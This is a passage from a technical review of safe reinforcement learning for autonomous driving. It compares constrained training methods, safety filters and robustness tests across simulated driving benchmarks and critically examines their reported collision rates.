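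One approach trains the policy with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. The cost comes from a hand-designed safety index, which rises as another vehicle gets closer or approaches faster. The policy incurs a cost if it moves from a safe state to an unsafe one, or if the index does not fall fast enough in a state that is already unsafe. This resembles a barrier condition, but training only discourages violations.

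Fischer and colleagues compared the combination with each of its two parts in 1,000 simulated drives on a three-lane highway. A drive ended if the car collided or left the road.

| Traffic | Method | Drives with a collision or road exit | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Learned policy | 30.8% | 23.1 m/s |
| Light | Planner | 62.5% | 24.4 m/s |
| Light | SRMPC | 21.5% | 24.6 m/s |
| Dense | Learned policy | 54.0% | 22.5 m/s |
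| Dense | Planner | 78.8% | 24.8 m/s |
| Dense | SRMPC | 35.3% | 24.5 m/s |

SRMPC failed far less often than the planner at nearly the same speed. But it still failed in more than a fifth of drives in light traffic, even though the other cars never changed lanes.

Fischer and colleagues soften the planner's collision constraints with slack variables, which let the planner break a constraint at a penalty so that it always finds a solution. The planner can then return a trajectory that leads to a collision. The results don't show how many failures involved such a trajectory and how many came from wrong predictions or the simplified model of the car. The planner failed more often than the learned policy in both kinds of traffic, so moving the constraints outside learning did not by itself make the car safer.

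### The cost in braking

Suppose a car follows another at the 43 metres required in the RSS example, and a third car cuts in 20 metres ahead of it. All three travel at 20 m/s. After its half-second response, the following car has to brake at 4 m/s² for about a second, slowing to 16 m/s, before the gap is large enough again. In dense traffic, another driver may cut into the new gap and force the following car to brake again. The assumed braking rates affect both the car's safety and how much it disrupts traffic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set them.

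Wang trained policies on drone recordings of German highways and measured whether filtered cars still reached their goals. In recorded test scenes, a policy trained and tested with the filter reached its goal in 93% of drives, compared with 83% for a policy without it. In a traffic simulator where other cars reacted, the filtered policy reached its goal in only 69% of drives, compared with 88% without the filter. These goal rates do not measure how hard the cars braked. The filtered policy had no collisions in either test, while the unfiltered policy collided in 3.1% of recorded scenes and 0.9% of simulated ones.

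Penalizing the policy for every correction by the filter reduced the performance loss. In the simulator, a filtered policy trained with this penalty reached its goal in 82% of drives, again without a collision. Much of that loss therefore seems to come from how the policy learns to use the filter.

### Learning behind a filter

If a safety filter reduces the policy's proposed acceleration from 3 m/s² to 1 m/s², the training data can pair the outcome with either the proposed or the executed action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, because their update changes how likely the policy is to propose it again. Off-policy algorithms can also store the executed action and treat the filter as an expert.

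If the data contain the proposed action rather than the executed one, the policy learns that unsafe proposals are harmless. When the check reduces proposed accelerations of 3, 4 and 5 m/s² to 1 m/s², all three have the same result, so training does not favor the safest of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing.

The effect is worse when training treats the filter as part of the policy and computes gradients through it. In the closed form above, adding a multiple of $g(s)$ to an action that still needs correction does not change the filter's output, so the gradient is zero in the direction of the filter's correction. A penalty on the difference between the proposed and executed actions restores some of the missing information.

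Filtering also keeps dangerous situations out of the data, so the policy gets little practice handling them. When Wang removed the filter after training, the policy collided in 29% of the recorded test scenes, nearly ten times as often as the policy trained without a filter. With the penalty for corrections, the collision rate was 4%.

A policy that depends on its filter is acceptable if the filter is always on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can still reach the best performance possible under the safety constraint, provided that the same filter runs after deployment. But if the filter blocks safe actions, the policy can't use them, however long it trains. A learned filter can also let unsafe actions through. *FAITH* (2026) trains its filter alongside the policy and acknowledges that the theoretical result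 for an exact filter does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe.

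## Controlled comparisons in driving simulators

Because safety proofs hold only under their assumptions, researchers also have to measure how often each method fails. Most start in a simulator, where every method can face the same traffic. In the experiments below, no constrained method eliminated violations in dense traffic. Several apparent safety gains came partly from other factors, such as a better network, built-in driving rules or a car that barely moved.

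### What a simulator controls

A simulator can test every policy on the same roads, with the same traffic density and vehicle physics, and count violations the same way. If only the training method differs, any difference in crashes should come from the method or from chance, since each neural network starts from random values and explores at random. Researchers therefore repeat the training for each method several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine these random choices.

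Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that MetaDrive can generate new traffic at every reset even if the scenario stays the same. They fixed the traffic in their tests and created a new simulator for each drive.

Simulators also leave out much of what makes driving hard. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a tension between speed and realism. Fast simulators represent a car as a box with an exact position and speed, so the policy never has to recognize one through rain or glare. Simulated road users usually follow programmed rules. In the intersection study below, they predict each vehicle's position over the next two seconds and yield by right of way. A policy that crashes often in this orderly traffic is unlikely to do better on a real road.

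### Five methods in SafeRL-Kit

Early work often adapted a single algorithm to driving. In 2020, for example, Wen and colleagues introduced Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization, which runs several synchronized actors to make Constrained Policy Optimization converge faster. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared five methods in a common framework, SafeRL-Kit. They used the same network size and underlying algorithm for all five, and trained each with five seeds.

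The comparison used two tasks, both with a target of zero unsafe steps. In SpeedLimit, a simulated race car earns reward for driving along an avenue, and every step above 1.5 m/s counts as unsafe. In MetaDrive, the car has to reach its destination without colliding or leaving the road, in traffic twice as dense as in the original MetaDrive paper.

| Method | SpeedLimit: unsafe steps per drive | MetaDrive: success rate | MetaDrive: unsafe steps per drive |
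|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 76 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Recovery RL | 187 | 78% | 14.2 |
| Lagrangian | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Exact penalty | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |

No method met the discounted cost limit of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues set. Feasible Actor-Critic, which gives each state its own multiplier, came closest on MetaDrive, but about 1% of its steps were still unsafe. At $\gamma=0.99$, a steady 1% adds up to a discounted cost of about 1 over a long drive, which is ten times the limit.

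These costs count unsafe steps, so an average of 3.3 per drive could mean a 33-step scrape in one of every ten drives, or three or four unsafe steps in every drive.

A policy can also lower its cost by driving less, so the fairest comparison is between policies that complete the task about equally often. The safety layer and the exact penalty both succeeded on 73% of MetaDrive drives, but the exact penalty had a third as many unsafe steps. The Lagrangian method succeeded on 74%, but its results varied so much between seeds that the 95% interval for its cost runs from 4.4 to 14.1. Five seeds are too few to show that it was safer than the safety layer. Feasible Actor-Critic had the lowest cost but also the lowest success rate, so the table doesn't show whether it or the exact penalty is better.

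The exact penalty was easier to tune than the two methods with multipliers. It gave almost identical results once its weight was large enough, whereas the results of the other two, especially Feasible Actor-Critic, depended strongly on the multiplier's learning rate. The exact penalty was also the method Zhang and colleagues were proposing.

### Opposite results for Recovery RL

Recovery RL had the highest cost on both tasks, although Thananjeyan and colleagues had found that it clearly beat constrained optimization. They measured the ratio of successes to violations, but this choice of measure doesn't explain the reversal. Recovery RL still comes last when the MetaDrive success rate is divided by the cost, with 0.055 compared to 0.21 for Feasible Actor-Critic.

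One likely cause is a lack of data on violations. Recovery RL originally relied on pretraining with deliberate violations, but Zhang and colleagues pretrained none of the five methods, so Recovery RL's critic had to learn from whatever violations the policy happened to cause. They trained the critic without using it during the first fifth of the run.

The original method ended each run at its first violation, but Zhang and colleagues let drives continue. They still used the original formula for $Q_{\text{risk}}$, which gives every violation a risk of 1, however long it lasts.

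In SpeedLimit, for example, a car far above the limit will still be above it at the next step, whether it brakes or accelerates. Both actions have a risk of exactly 1, so minimizing risk does not favor braking. A critic that adds up all future costs would give braking a lower total, because braking ends the violation sooner. This may be why Recovery RL spent at least 37% of its steps above the limit, although Zhang and colleagues suspect errors in the risk critic.

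Most obstacles in the original tasks stood still, whereas other vehicles in MetaDrive move constantly. Zhang and colleagues also used the same discount factor (0.99) and risk threshold (0.1) for both tasks instead of tuning them for each. Neither paper varied all these factors one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

SafeRL-Kit also changed the safety layer. The original layer learned to predict a continuous signal before the main training. In SafeRL-Kit, it learns alongside the policy and predicts a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on impact, which a linear model predicts poorly. The benchmark therefore ranks five particular implementations, two of which lack parts that their inventors relied on.

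### A risk critic at an intersection

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, simulated left turns, straight crossings and right turns at an intersection without traffic lights. Up to ten other cars started at 6 to 10 m/s, and the policy had 25 seconds to get through.

The program counts predicted collisions to make the cost less sparse. It projects every vehicle's path, assuming the others keep their speed and rate of turn, and enlarges each vehicle's outline by 20% to 50%. If two outlines overlap, the policy incurs a cost that rises with its vehicle's speed.

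A Lagrangian method trains the policy on this cost. During a drive, the risk critic checks each proposed action against a threshold of 0.05. If the risk is higher, up to 50 small gradient steps move the action towards lower risk while keeping it close to the original. The correction stops after 50 steps even if the action still fails the check, so the threshold isn't a hard constraint.

The network also uses attention, which learns how much weight to give each surrounding vehicle. The network's output doesn't depend on the order in which the vehicles are listed. An ordinary network receives the vehicles as a fixed list, so when one car passes another, their places may swap and the input changes abruptly although the traffic has hardly changed.

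The table gives the share of test drives in which the car collided or left the road, with 500 drives per task. All versions build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm.

| Version of SAC | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety term | 20.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| Penalty for coming too close | 17.6% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Lagrangian | 17.4% | 11.6% | 8.8% |
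| Risk critic with action correction | 13.2% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Attention only | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Attention, risk critic and correction | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The full method had far fewer collisions than the Lagrangian baseline, but that baseline lacked attention, and a policy that represents traffic inaccurately will estimate gaps poorly under any safety limit used in training. Attention alone reduced the left-turn collision rate from 20.4% to 4.8%, a larger reduction than any safety mechanism achieved without attention.

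In the left turn, the Lagrangian method performed about the same as a plain penalty. Both succeeded on about 80% of drives and collided on about 17.5%. CPO did worst, with collisions on 38.4% of drives.

Adding the risk critic and correction to the attention network reduced left-turn collisions from 24 to 14 in 500 drives, but seven more drives ran out of time, so only three more reached the destination. The difference of ten collisions could be due to chance. Over all three tasks, collisions fell from 65 to 24 in 1,500 drives, which is better evidence that the safety mechanism helped.

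At every step, the reward subtracts the squared distance to the destination, so a slow turn accumulates a large penalty. Leng and colleagues suggest that this led the baselines to drive too fast. Plain SAC averaged 12.3 m/s in the left turn, although the reward set a target of 9 m/s. Some of the collisions may therefore come from the reward rather than from the lack of a constraint.

### Overtaking with a world model

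A risk critic summarizes future risk as a single number, whereas a world model predicts how the scene will develop, so a planner can compare whole sequences of actions before the car moves. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model on a simulated four-lane highway.

The planner takes candidate actions from three sources: a policy trained with a Lagrangian method, the planner's own previous solution, and a set of driving rules. The world model predicts the results of each candidate over 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The planner discards every candidate whose predicted cost exceeds a budget and picks from the rest by predicted reward. If good candidates differ widely, which suggests unpredictable traffic, the system gives the rules more weight.

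Longer predictions did not help. With 20 steps, errors in the world model accumulated and training became unstable.

Liu and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds and tested it in 100 random trials per traffic density. Their success rate is the share of trials without a collision, whether or not the car overtook another vehicle.

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
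|---|---|---|---|
| World model with three sources | 100% | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| SafeDreamer | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.5% |
| SAC with a Lagrangian limit | 86.1% | 82.0% | 62.4% |
| SAC without a limit | 89.0% | 81.0% | 58.0% |
| Driving rules alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The new method had far fewer collisions than the other learning methods and earned a higher reward than SafeDreamer, an earlier method that combines a world model with a safety constraint. But cars controlled by the driving rules alone never crashed. The surrounding cars followed the same two rule sets, one for speed and one for lane changes, so they behaved much as those rules assume and were more predictable than human drivers would be.

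The rule-based driving may also have been slower. Liu and colleagues report no speed or reward for it, so their results don't show how much driving performance the learned planner gained in return for its collisions.

Removing the rules from the combined system lowered the share of collision-free drives to 85.4%, about the same as SafeDreamer's in medium traffic, and raised the average speed from 30.8 to 32.3 m/s. Much of the system's safety therefore came from the rules, which involve no learning. The Lagrangian limit had little effect by itself, since SAC did about as well without it in light and medium traffic.

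### Can an image model warn of a collision?

In most driving benchmarks, the cost appears only after the car hits something. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) proposed an earlier warning in *Seeing Before Colliding*. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description, without further training.

CLIP compares frames from the simulator with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The safe score adds a small bonus to the reward. The danger score, averaged over a batch of training drives, raises or lowers the Lagrange multiplier. The policy does not take the images as input.

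The June paper claimed that CLIP recognizes danger before a collision, so training can respond in advance. The September paper, by the same authors, retested the claim with more training runs and test drives and withdrew it. The table gives the share of MetaDrive drives that both papers call catastrophes, meaning those with a cost above 100, four times the budget.

| MetaDrive setting | June: without CLIP | June: with CLIP | September: without CLIP | September: with CLIP |
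|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

In June, the benefit appeared in medium traffic, which the paper attributed to merging cars being visible several steps in advance. In September, there was no benefit in medium traffic but a clear one in the hard setting, which had the densest traffic and largest map. The 95% interval for the reduction in the hard setting is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points.

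Chance in training can produce changes of this size. Tetteh and Fleming trained the same configuration in two sets of runs, and the catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7 to 8 points in each setting. On the four hard-setting seeds that both sets shared, the rates differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the reported improvement of 12.2 points.

All the test scenarios in the June paper belonged to the training pool, although the paper described them as held out. MetaDrive selects a scenario using the remainder when the seed is divided by the number of scenarios. With 10,000 training scenarios, test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 give remainders 0 to 19, which correspond to scenarios in the training pool. The September tests have the same limitation, which the paper acknowledges.

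Two further results contradict the claim of anticipation. The danger score had almost no effect on the multiplier, contributing at most 0.005 when the typical gap between cost and budget was about 15. Averaging over a batch also discards the order of events, so even a perfect warning signal would have lost its timing.

CLIP's scores didn't rise before collisions either. On a simulated racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the scores could identify moments from 1 to 40 steps before contact, but all the scores were lower on average at those moments than at others. They didn't repeat this test in MetaDrive, so the scores might still give an early warning there.

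The reward bonus probably caused the improvement in the hard setting. CLIP's confidence there was nearly always high, so the bonus hardly varied with danger. It therefore rewarded the car for every step that the drive continued, including steps spent waiting.

The cars became less active with CLIP: 28.6% of drives had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% without it. When these drives are excluded to compare results at equal task success, CLIP lowers the catastrophe rate from 33% to 27%, about half the 12-point reduction across all drives.

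Returns on the racetrack were misleading for a related reason. The June paper reported substantial returns for the new method and almost none for ordinary constrained algorithms, but these returns included CLIP's bonus. One set of policies had a return of 31.8 in training with the bonus and 0.06 in tests without it. No policy completed any of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and policies that travelled less had lower costs.

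### Plain penalties at very large scale

Training in the studies above lasted about a million steps or less, except in the intersection study, where it may have been slightly longer. At ten steps per second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving. Training that short will rarely include a situation that occurs once in a thousand hours.

Self-play offers far more experience. Every car in the simulation runs a copy of the same policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The best-known example in driving is Gigaflow, from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), which uses ordinary penalties for collisions, without a cost budget. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that Gigaflow's policy covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures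 from the road).

Sisask and colleagues' version gives each simulated driver a different collision penalty, which the policy receives as an input. Some drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignore them. The researchers set the penalty to its maximum for testing.

Even the maximum collision penalty is modest. A collision at 10 m/s carries a penalty of 2, which cancels the reward from eight waypoints at 0.25 each. It also ends the drive, so the car loses all later rewards. A small penalty can still make crashes rare if the car can avoid them with almost no loss of progress, because the benefit $b$ of reckless driving is then tiny too in the inequality $r>b/p$ from the analysis of crash penalties. Large-scale training may help by finding manoeuvres that are both safe and fast.

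The figure of 3 million kilometres describes a policy driving among copies of itself, which react as it would, so it is not an estimate for public roads. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can diverge from human behaviour and may not coordinate safely with people. *SHRED* (2026) adds that all of Gigaflow's vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists shared the same basic model of movement, and *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's maps were all synthetic. *Pictura* (2026) points out that the policy also received exact information about its surroundings, which hardly any on-board sensors can supply.

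In CARLA, where the other cars aren't copies of its policy, Gigaflow achieved driving scores of 92, 93 and 99 out of 100 on three benchmarks, but it collided with other vehicles on two of them.

Sisask and colleagues tried to repeat the approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their policies had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and trained for 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. The better policy collected 57 years of driving experience in that time. It scored 23 on the CARLA benchmark Longest6, compared with Gigaflow's 92. Its rate of collisions with vehicles was similar to Gigaflow's, at 0.10 compared with 0.08 on the benchmark's scale, but it completed only 67% of the average route.

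Many of the other failures came from how the reward defined a violation. In training, the policy lost reward if it crossed a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they watched to this behavior. Most of the others occurred because CARLA applies a different rule to cars that have already crossed the line when the light changes.

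A cost budget would not have prevented the detour, because a cost based on the same line would have been zero.

The policy also received no penalty for passing a stop sign, because the map of Tartu did not distinguish them from yield signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations, the policy had no need to interact with another car, and in 14% it failed to stop and caused a dangerous situation.

### Test drives and rare crashes

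A few hundred test drives are enough to rank policies that crash often, but too few to measure a low crash rate. The driving rules had no collisions in 100 drives at each traffic density, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%. Leng and colleagues' best result, two collisions in 500 right turns, is compatible with a rate as high as about 1.3% at the same confidence level.

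In the September vision-language study, each method's 500 drives in the hard setting came from ten separately trained policies, with only 50 drives per policy. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many test drives they used in SafeRL-Kit.

Comparing two safe policies takes even more drives. Distinguishing a crash rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 drives per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the comparisons between constrained methods used close to that many drives.

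The rankings of methods in these comparisons may not hold at very low crash rates either. A policy that crashes on 17% of left turns is misjudging ordinary gaps, and a better network can correct much of that, but one that crashes once in 10,000 turns probably fails in unusual situations, where a different method may work best.

Computing time is no longer the main obstacle. At 25 seconds each, 235,000 drives add up to 68 days of driving, which would take less than an hour to simulate at the rate Sisask and colleagues collected their 57 years of experience. But extra drives reveal only the crashes that the simulated traffic can produce. If every simulated driver respects the right of way, more drives will not show how a policy responds to a driver who doesn't.

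## Whether limits hold when conditions change

A policy trained only among drivers who respect the right of way has met its safety limit only in that traffic. Suppose it crashes on 1% of drives, and then a kind of driver absent from training starts to appear on 5% of drives. If the policy crashes on one in five of the drives with such a driver, its overall crash rate nearly doubles, to 1.95%. If it crashes on all of them, the rate rises to almost 6%.

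A limit can also fail when the car's observations contain errors, whether accidental or chosen by an adversary. On simulated robots, training with disturbed observations brought costs back to a low level but considerably reduced reward. In driving simulations, an uncertainty estimate made a safety filter less obstructive, but violations still rose in denser traffic.

### Drivers unlike those in training

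Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, simulated a car merging into traffic. They varied how many drivers were cooperative and how those drivers made room. A reward function designed for one kind of traffic did not necessarily produce the best behavior in another. Constrained algorithms with a simple reward and cost were more robust and kept the car safe and efficient without tuning the reward.

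A fixed crash penalty deters a risky maneuver only if it outweighs the benefit, which grows when less cooperative drivers make the car wait longer. A limit on crashes stays the same in any traffic, although enforcing it may require weighting crashes differently during training.

Lagrangian training can find the new weight only if it takes place in the new traffic. Once training ends, the multiplier is fixed, and the policy doesn't respond to a rising crash rate.

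Kamran (2024), in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty*, trained policies for simulated intersections with crash penalties from 0.10 to 0.20 and a reward of 1 for success. Higher penalties made the policies safer but much slower, and even the highest did not prevent every collision. Kamran concludes that a developer who moves such a policy to new traffic has to either retrain it there or train it with a larger penalty from the start and accept more cautious driving.

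New traffic can also contain behavior that was absent from training. In Kamran's merging example, cooperative drivers in training slow down and open a large gap. Elsewhere, they may open a smaller gap or change lanes, and a policy that has learned to wait for large gaps may not recognize this as cooperation. Kamran therefore separates the estimate of each driver's intention from the decision to merge, so that a developer may need to replace only the estimator. The policy is also trained with wrong intentions to prepare it for the estimator's mistakes. This policy transferred to simulated merges with new driving styles. However, the model includes only two intentions, cooperative and non-cooperative, and assumes that each driver's intention stays the same throughout a merge.

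### How RUDC adjusts its safety filter

Li and colleagues' method, risk-sensitive and uncertainty-aware decision-making and control (RUDC), trains a policy on the CVaR of the return and checks the policy's actions with a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a safety margin can shrink. The filter's strictness depends on the uncertainty of the critics.

RUDC has five critics, each of which predicts a distribution of returns. Each critic trains on a slightly different, randomly selected set of data. Each also contains a fixed random network, whose effect the critic learns to cancel where data are plentiful. These fixed networks keep the critics' predictions different where data are scarce.

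For a proposed action, each critic gives a CVaR over the worst 25% of outcomes. The standard deviation of the five values, $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$, measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. The variance within each critic's worst 25%, averaged over the critics, gives $\sigma_{\text{ale}}^2$, a measure of chance in traffic. The total is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{epi}}^2+\sigma_{\text{ale}}^2}.$$

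If the five critics' CVaRs are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, and $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$ is 3, the total uncertainty is 3.3. If the CVaRs are more spread out, at −10, 5, 13, 22 and 30, and $\sigma_{\text{ale}}$ is still 3, the total rises to 14.2.

The filter then requires

$$\hat h_{t+1}+\hat w_t+\delta(\sigma)\;\ge\;(1-\beta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\hat h_{t+1}$ is the next safety margin according to a simple model of the car, and $\hat w_t$ is a learned correction for that model's errors. The term $\delta$ is positive when σ is below the 95th percentile of its usual distribution and negative above it. Beyond the 97.5th percentile, it falls twice as fast. RUDC therefore loosens the barrier condition about 95% of the time and tightens it only in the most uncertain 5%.

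Loosening the constraint weakens the guarantee. If the predictions are exact and δ stays constant, the margin can fall as low as $-\delta/\beta$, or $-10\delta$ when β = 0.1. The margin includes a safety buffer around each vehicle, so a slightly negative value means the car has entered the buffer, not that it has crashed.

If all five critics miss the same hazard, σ also stays low and the filter becomes looser than an ordinary one.

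### RUDC at ordinary and crowded intersections

Li and colleagues tested two versions, RUDC-T and RUDC-E, at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The versions use different higher-order barrier conditions. In ordinary traffic, with about 20 vehicles per kilometre, the car had to turn left, turn right or go straight. The harder test was unprotected left turns with about 30 vehicles per kilometre. They expected the denser traffic to produce more situations that were rare or poorly covered in training. The other cars followed the same programmed rules in both tests.

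A violation in the table is a drive that ended in a safety failure, such as a collision or a breach of traffic rules. Most other failures were drives that ran out of time.

| Method | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: violations | Dense left turn: success | Dense left turn: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 75.4% | 21.1% | 61.3% | 35.3% |
| Distributional SAC | 80.8% | 14.6% | 71.3% | 21.6% |
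| Lagrangian | 74.5% | 12.4% | 67.8% | 23.1% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 64.4% | 13.6% | 56.1% | 22.3% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% | 15.0% | 36.9% | 15.8% |
| Linear safety layer | 77.3% | 22.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 88.5% | 11.5% | 81.6% | 16.5% |
| RUDC-T | 92.3% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 7.9% |
| RUDC-E | 91.7% | 5.8% | 87.1% | 8.8% |

The two versions of RUDC had the fewest violations and the most successes in both tests. The Unrolling Safety Layer, which corrects risky actions in small gradient steps, came closest. RUDC-T's violation rate still rose by about three-quarters in the dense left turn, a slightly larger proportional increase than SAC's. RUDC kept its advantage because its rate was lower to begin with. Recovery RL's violation rate barely changed, but the method ran out of time in 47% of the dense left turns.

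The experiment doesn't show whether a limit that held in training still holds when traffic changes, because the Lagrangian baseline had probably already exceeded its limit of 0.2 in ordinary traffic. A collision or road departure had a cost of 5. If all the baseline's violations in ordinary traffic were of these kinds, they alone would add up to an average cost of 0.62 before discounting.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method. In the dense left turn:

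| Version | Success | Violations | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDC without the filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Filter without uncertainty adjustment | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| RUDC-T | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The filter halved the violations, and the uncertainty adjustment let the car complete its turns. The adjustment also led to more than twice as many violations as the strict filter, which had kept the car almost stationary. Because δ is usually positive, a filter that was always slightly looser might have worked equally well. Li and colleagues did not test one, so the gain may come from the looser condition rather than its response to uncertainty.

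A single drive illustrates an unfamiliar scene, an intersection blocked by three crashed cars. The uncertainty rose sharply as the car approached, and the car braked, crept around the wreckage and yielded to an oncoming vehicle. Uncertainty rose again near the exit, and the car again got through. The mechanism worked as intended here, but one success is little evidence of how often the critics would miss such a danger.

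### Noisy measurements at an intersection

RUDC's filter calculates distances from observed positions, so an error in position can let an unsafe action pass. The worst-case check that Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues used at intersections with a blocked view allows for such errors by assuming that any detected vehicle's distance and speed may be wrong by three standard deviations. It also assumes that a vehicle may be hidden just out of sight. An action passes only if the car could still stop before the other vehicle's path or clear it in time.

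Kamran trained the policies with noise that had a standard deviation of 1 metre for distance and 2 m/s for speed, then tested them in simulation with more noise. None of the policies collided in the benchmark drives, which had up to twice the training noise.

The check intervened more harshly as noise increased. Kamran measured this by the sum of the squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) that the check imposed on each drive. For the fastest setting of the risk-sensitive policy, this sum rose from 25 without noise to 43 at twice the training noise. Intervention increased further at higher noise levels, although a more cautious setting of the CVaR parameter reduced it.

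The guarantee assumes that measurement errors never exceed three standard deviations, which is always true in Kamran's simulator. With ordinary Gaussian errors, a vehicle would be closer than the check allows for in about 0.13% of measurements. At one decision every 0.3 seconds, the chance of at least one such error in ten seconds is about 4%, if the errors are independent. Most of these errors wouldn't cause a crash, but the check could no longer rule one out. The check also doesn't protect against a visible vehicle that the sensors fail to detect.

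### How cost can rise while reward stays high

Errors in the observations can make a policy more dangerous without making it perform worse. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, explain this with "tempting" policies, which have a higher return than the best policy that stays within the safety limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no policy within it can have a higher return than the best one. An observation error that raises the return above that level therefore always makes the policy break the limit.

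The car in the earlier example turns assertively on a third of its drives, which gives an average return of 4.7 and an average cost of 0.1, exactly its budget. If a sensor error makes oncoming cars look farther away and the car turns assertively on half of its drives, the return rises to 6. Someone who monitors only the reward would see an improvement, but the cost rises to 0.15, which is over the budget.

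The optimal policy is especially vulnerable because it uses its whole cost budget whenever another policy would earn more reward by exceeding the limit. If any budget were left, using that other policy on a few more drives would earn more reward. Any disturbance that adds cost therefore pushes the optimal policy over the limit immediately.

Monitoring the cost signal instead helps only if its measurement is independent of the error. If the cost of driving too close is calculated from the same sensor that overestimates the gap, the recorded cost stays low. A collision sensor would avoid this error, but it would register the impact too late to prevent it.

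Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks, none of which involved road traffic. A small car, a drone and a four-legged robot had to move fast between two boundaries or circle within a safe area. Policies trained with a PID Lagrangian method had low costs without disturbances. The researchers then added errors to the observations, within a small fixed range, that would most increase either the cost or the reward.

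Errors chosen to increase reward were highly effective at increasing cost. In the car's running task, average cost per episode rose from 0.2 to 184, while reward rose from 561 to 625. Reward also rose in three of the other five tasks. It fell by 34% in the car's circling task and by 83% in the drone's, so monitoring reward would have revealed the problem in those two.

A common robustness test uses errors that change the policy's actions as much as possible. These errors lowered the reward but often did not raise the cost, perhaps because the robot stayed away from dangerous areas. A policy can therefore pass this test and still be unsafe under other errors of the same size.

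### Training with disturbed observations

Adversarial training exposes the policy to harmful disturbances while it learns. Liu and colleagues added errors to the observations during data collection, gradually made them larger, and applied the cost budget to the resulting drives. The table shows the effect of training and testing with errors chosen to increase reward.

| Task | Cost with errors, ordinary training | Cost with errors, adversarial training | Reward lost without errors |
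|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, running | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circling | 89 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone, circling | 20 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 81 | 3.0 | 34% |

Adversarial training removed most of the added cost, but the policies earned 11% to 49% less reward even when their observations were correct. A similar loss in a car could mean longer waits at every intersection, even when all its sensors work.

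The same policies also held up against errors chosen to increase cost, with average costs between 0.02 and 6.8. Policies trained against cost-increasing errors did less well against reward-increasing errors, with costs of up to 13.5. Training with random errors worked poorly. In the car's running task, the cost under reward-increasing errors was 184, the same as with ordinary training.

In theory, a policy that meets its budget under the most harmful error also meets it under every other error of the same size, but the algorithm uses learned critics to search for the most harmful errors and may miss them. The tests used the same error size as training, so they don't show what happens when a sensor is less accurate than expected.

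Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage that small errors can do to any policy that meets its budget $d$. Let $\xi$ be the largest change in action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, that an allowed error can cause. Let $p$ be the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. If the cost per step is at most 1, then

$$J_C\le d+2\xi\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

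With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\xi=0.01$, the permitted excess is about 980, almost ten times the largest possible cost return. Keeping the excess below 0.1 would require errors that change action probabilities by no more than about 0.0005 percentage points. The formula still shows that smaller errors, a policy that reacts smoothly to its observations, and more distance from unsafe states help limit the excess.

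An ensemble of critics like RUDC's may not detect deliberate sensor errors. The altered observations differ only slightly from ordinary ones, so the critics' estimates could still be similar. RUDC's published tests changed the traffic but did not include such errors.

### Attacks on cooperating agents

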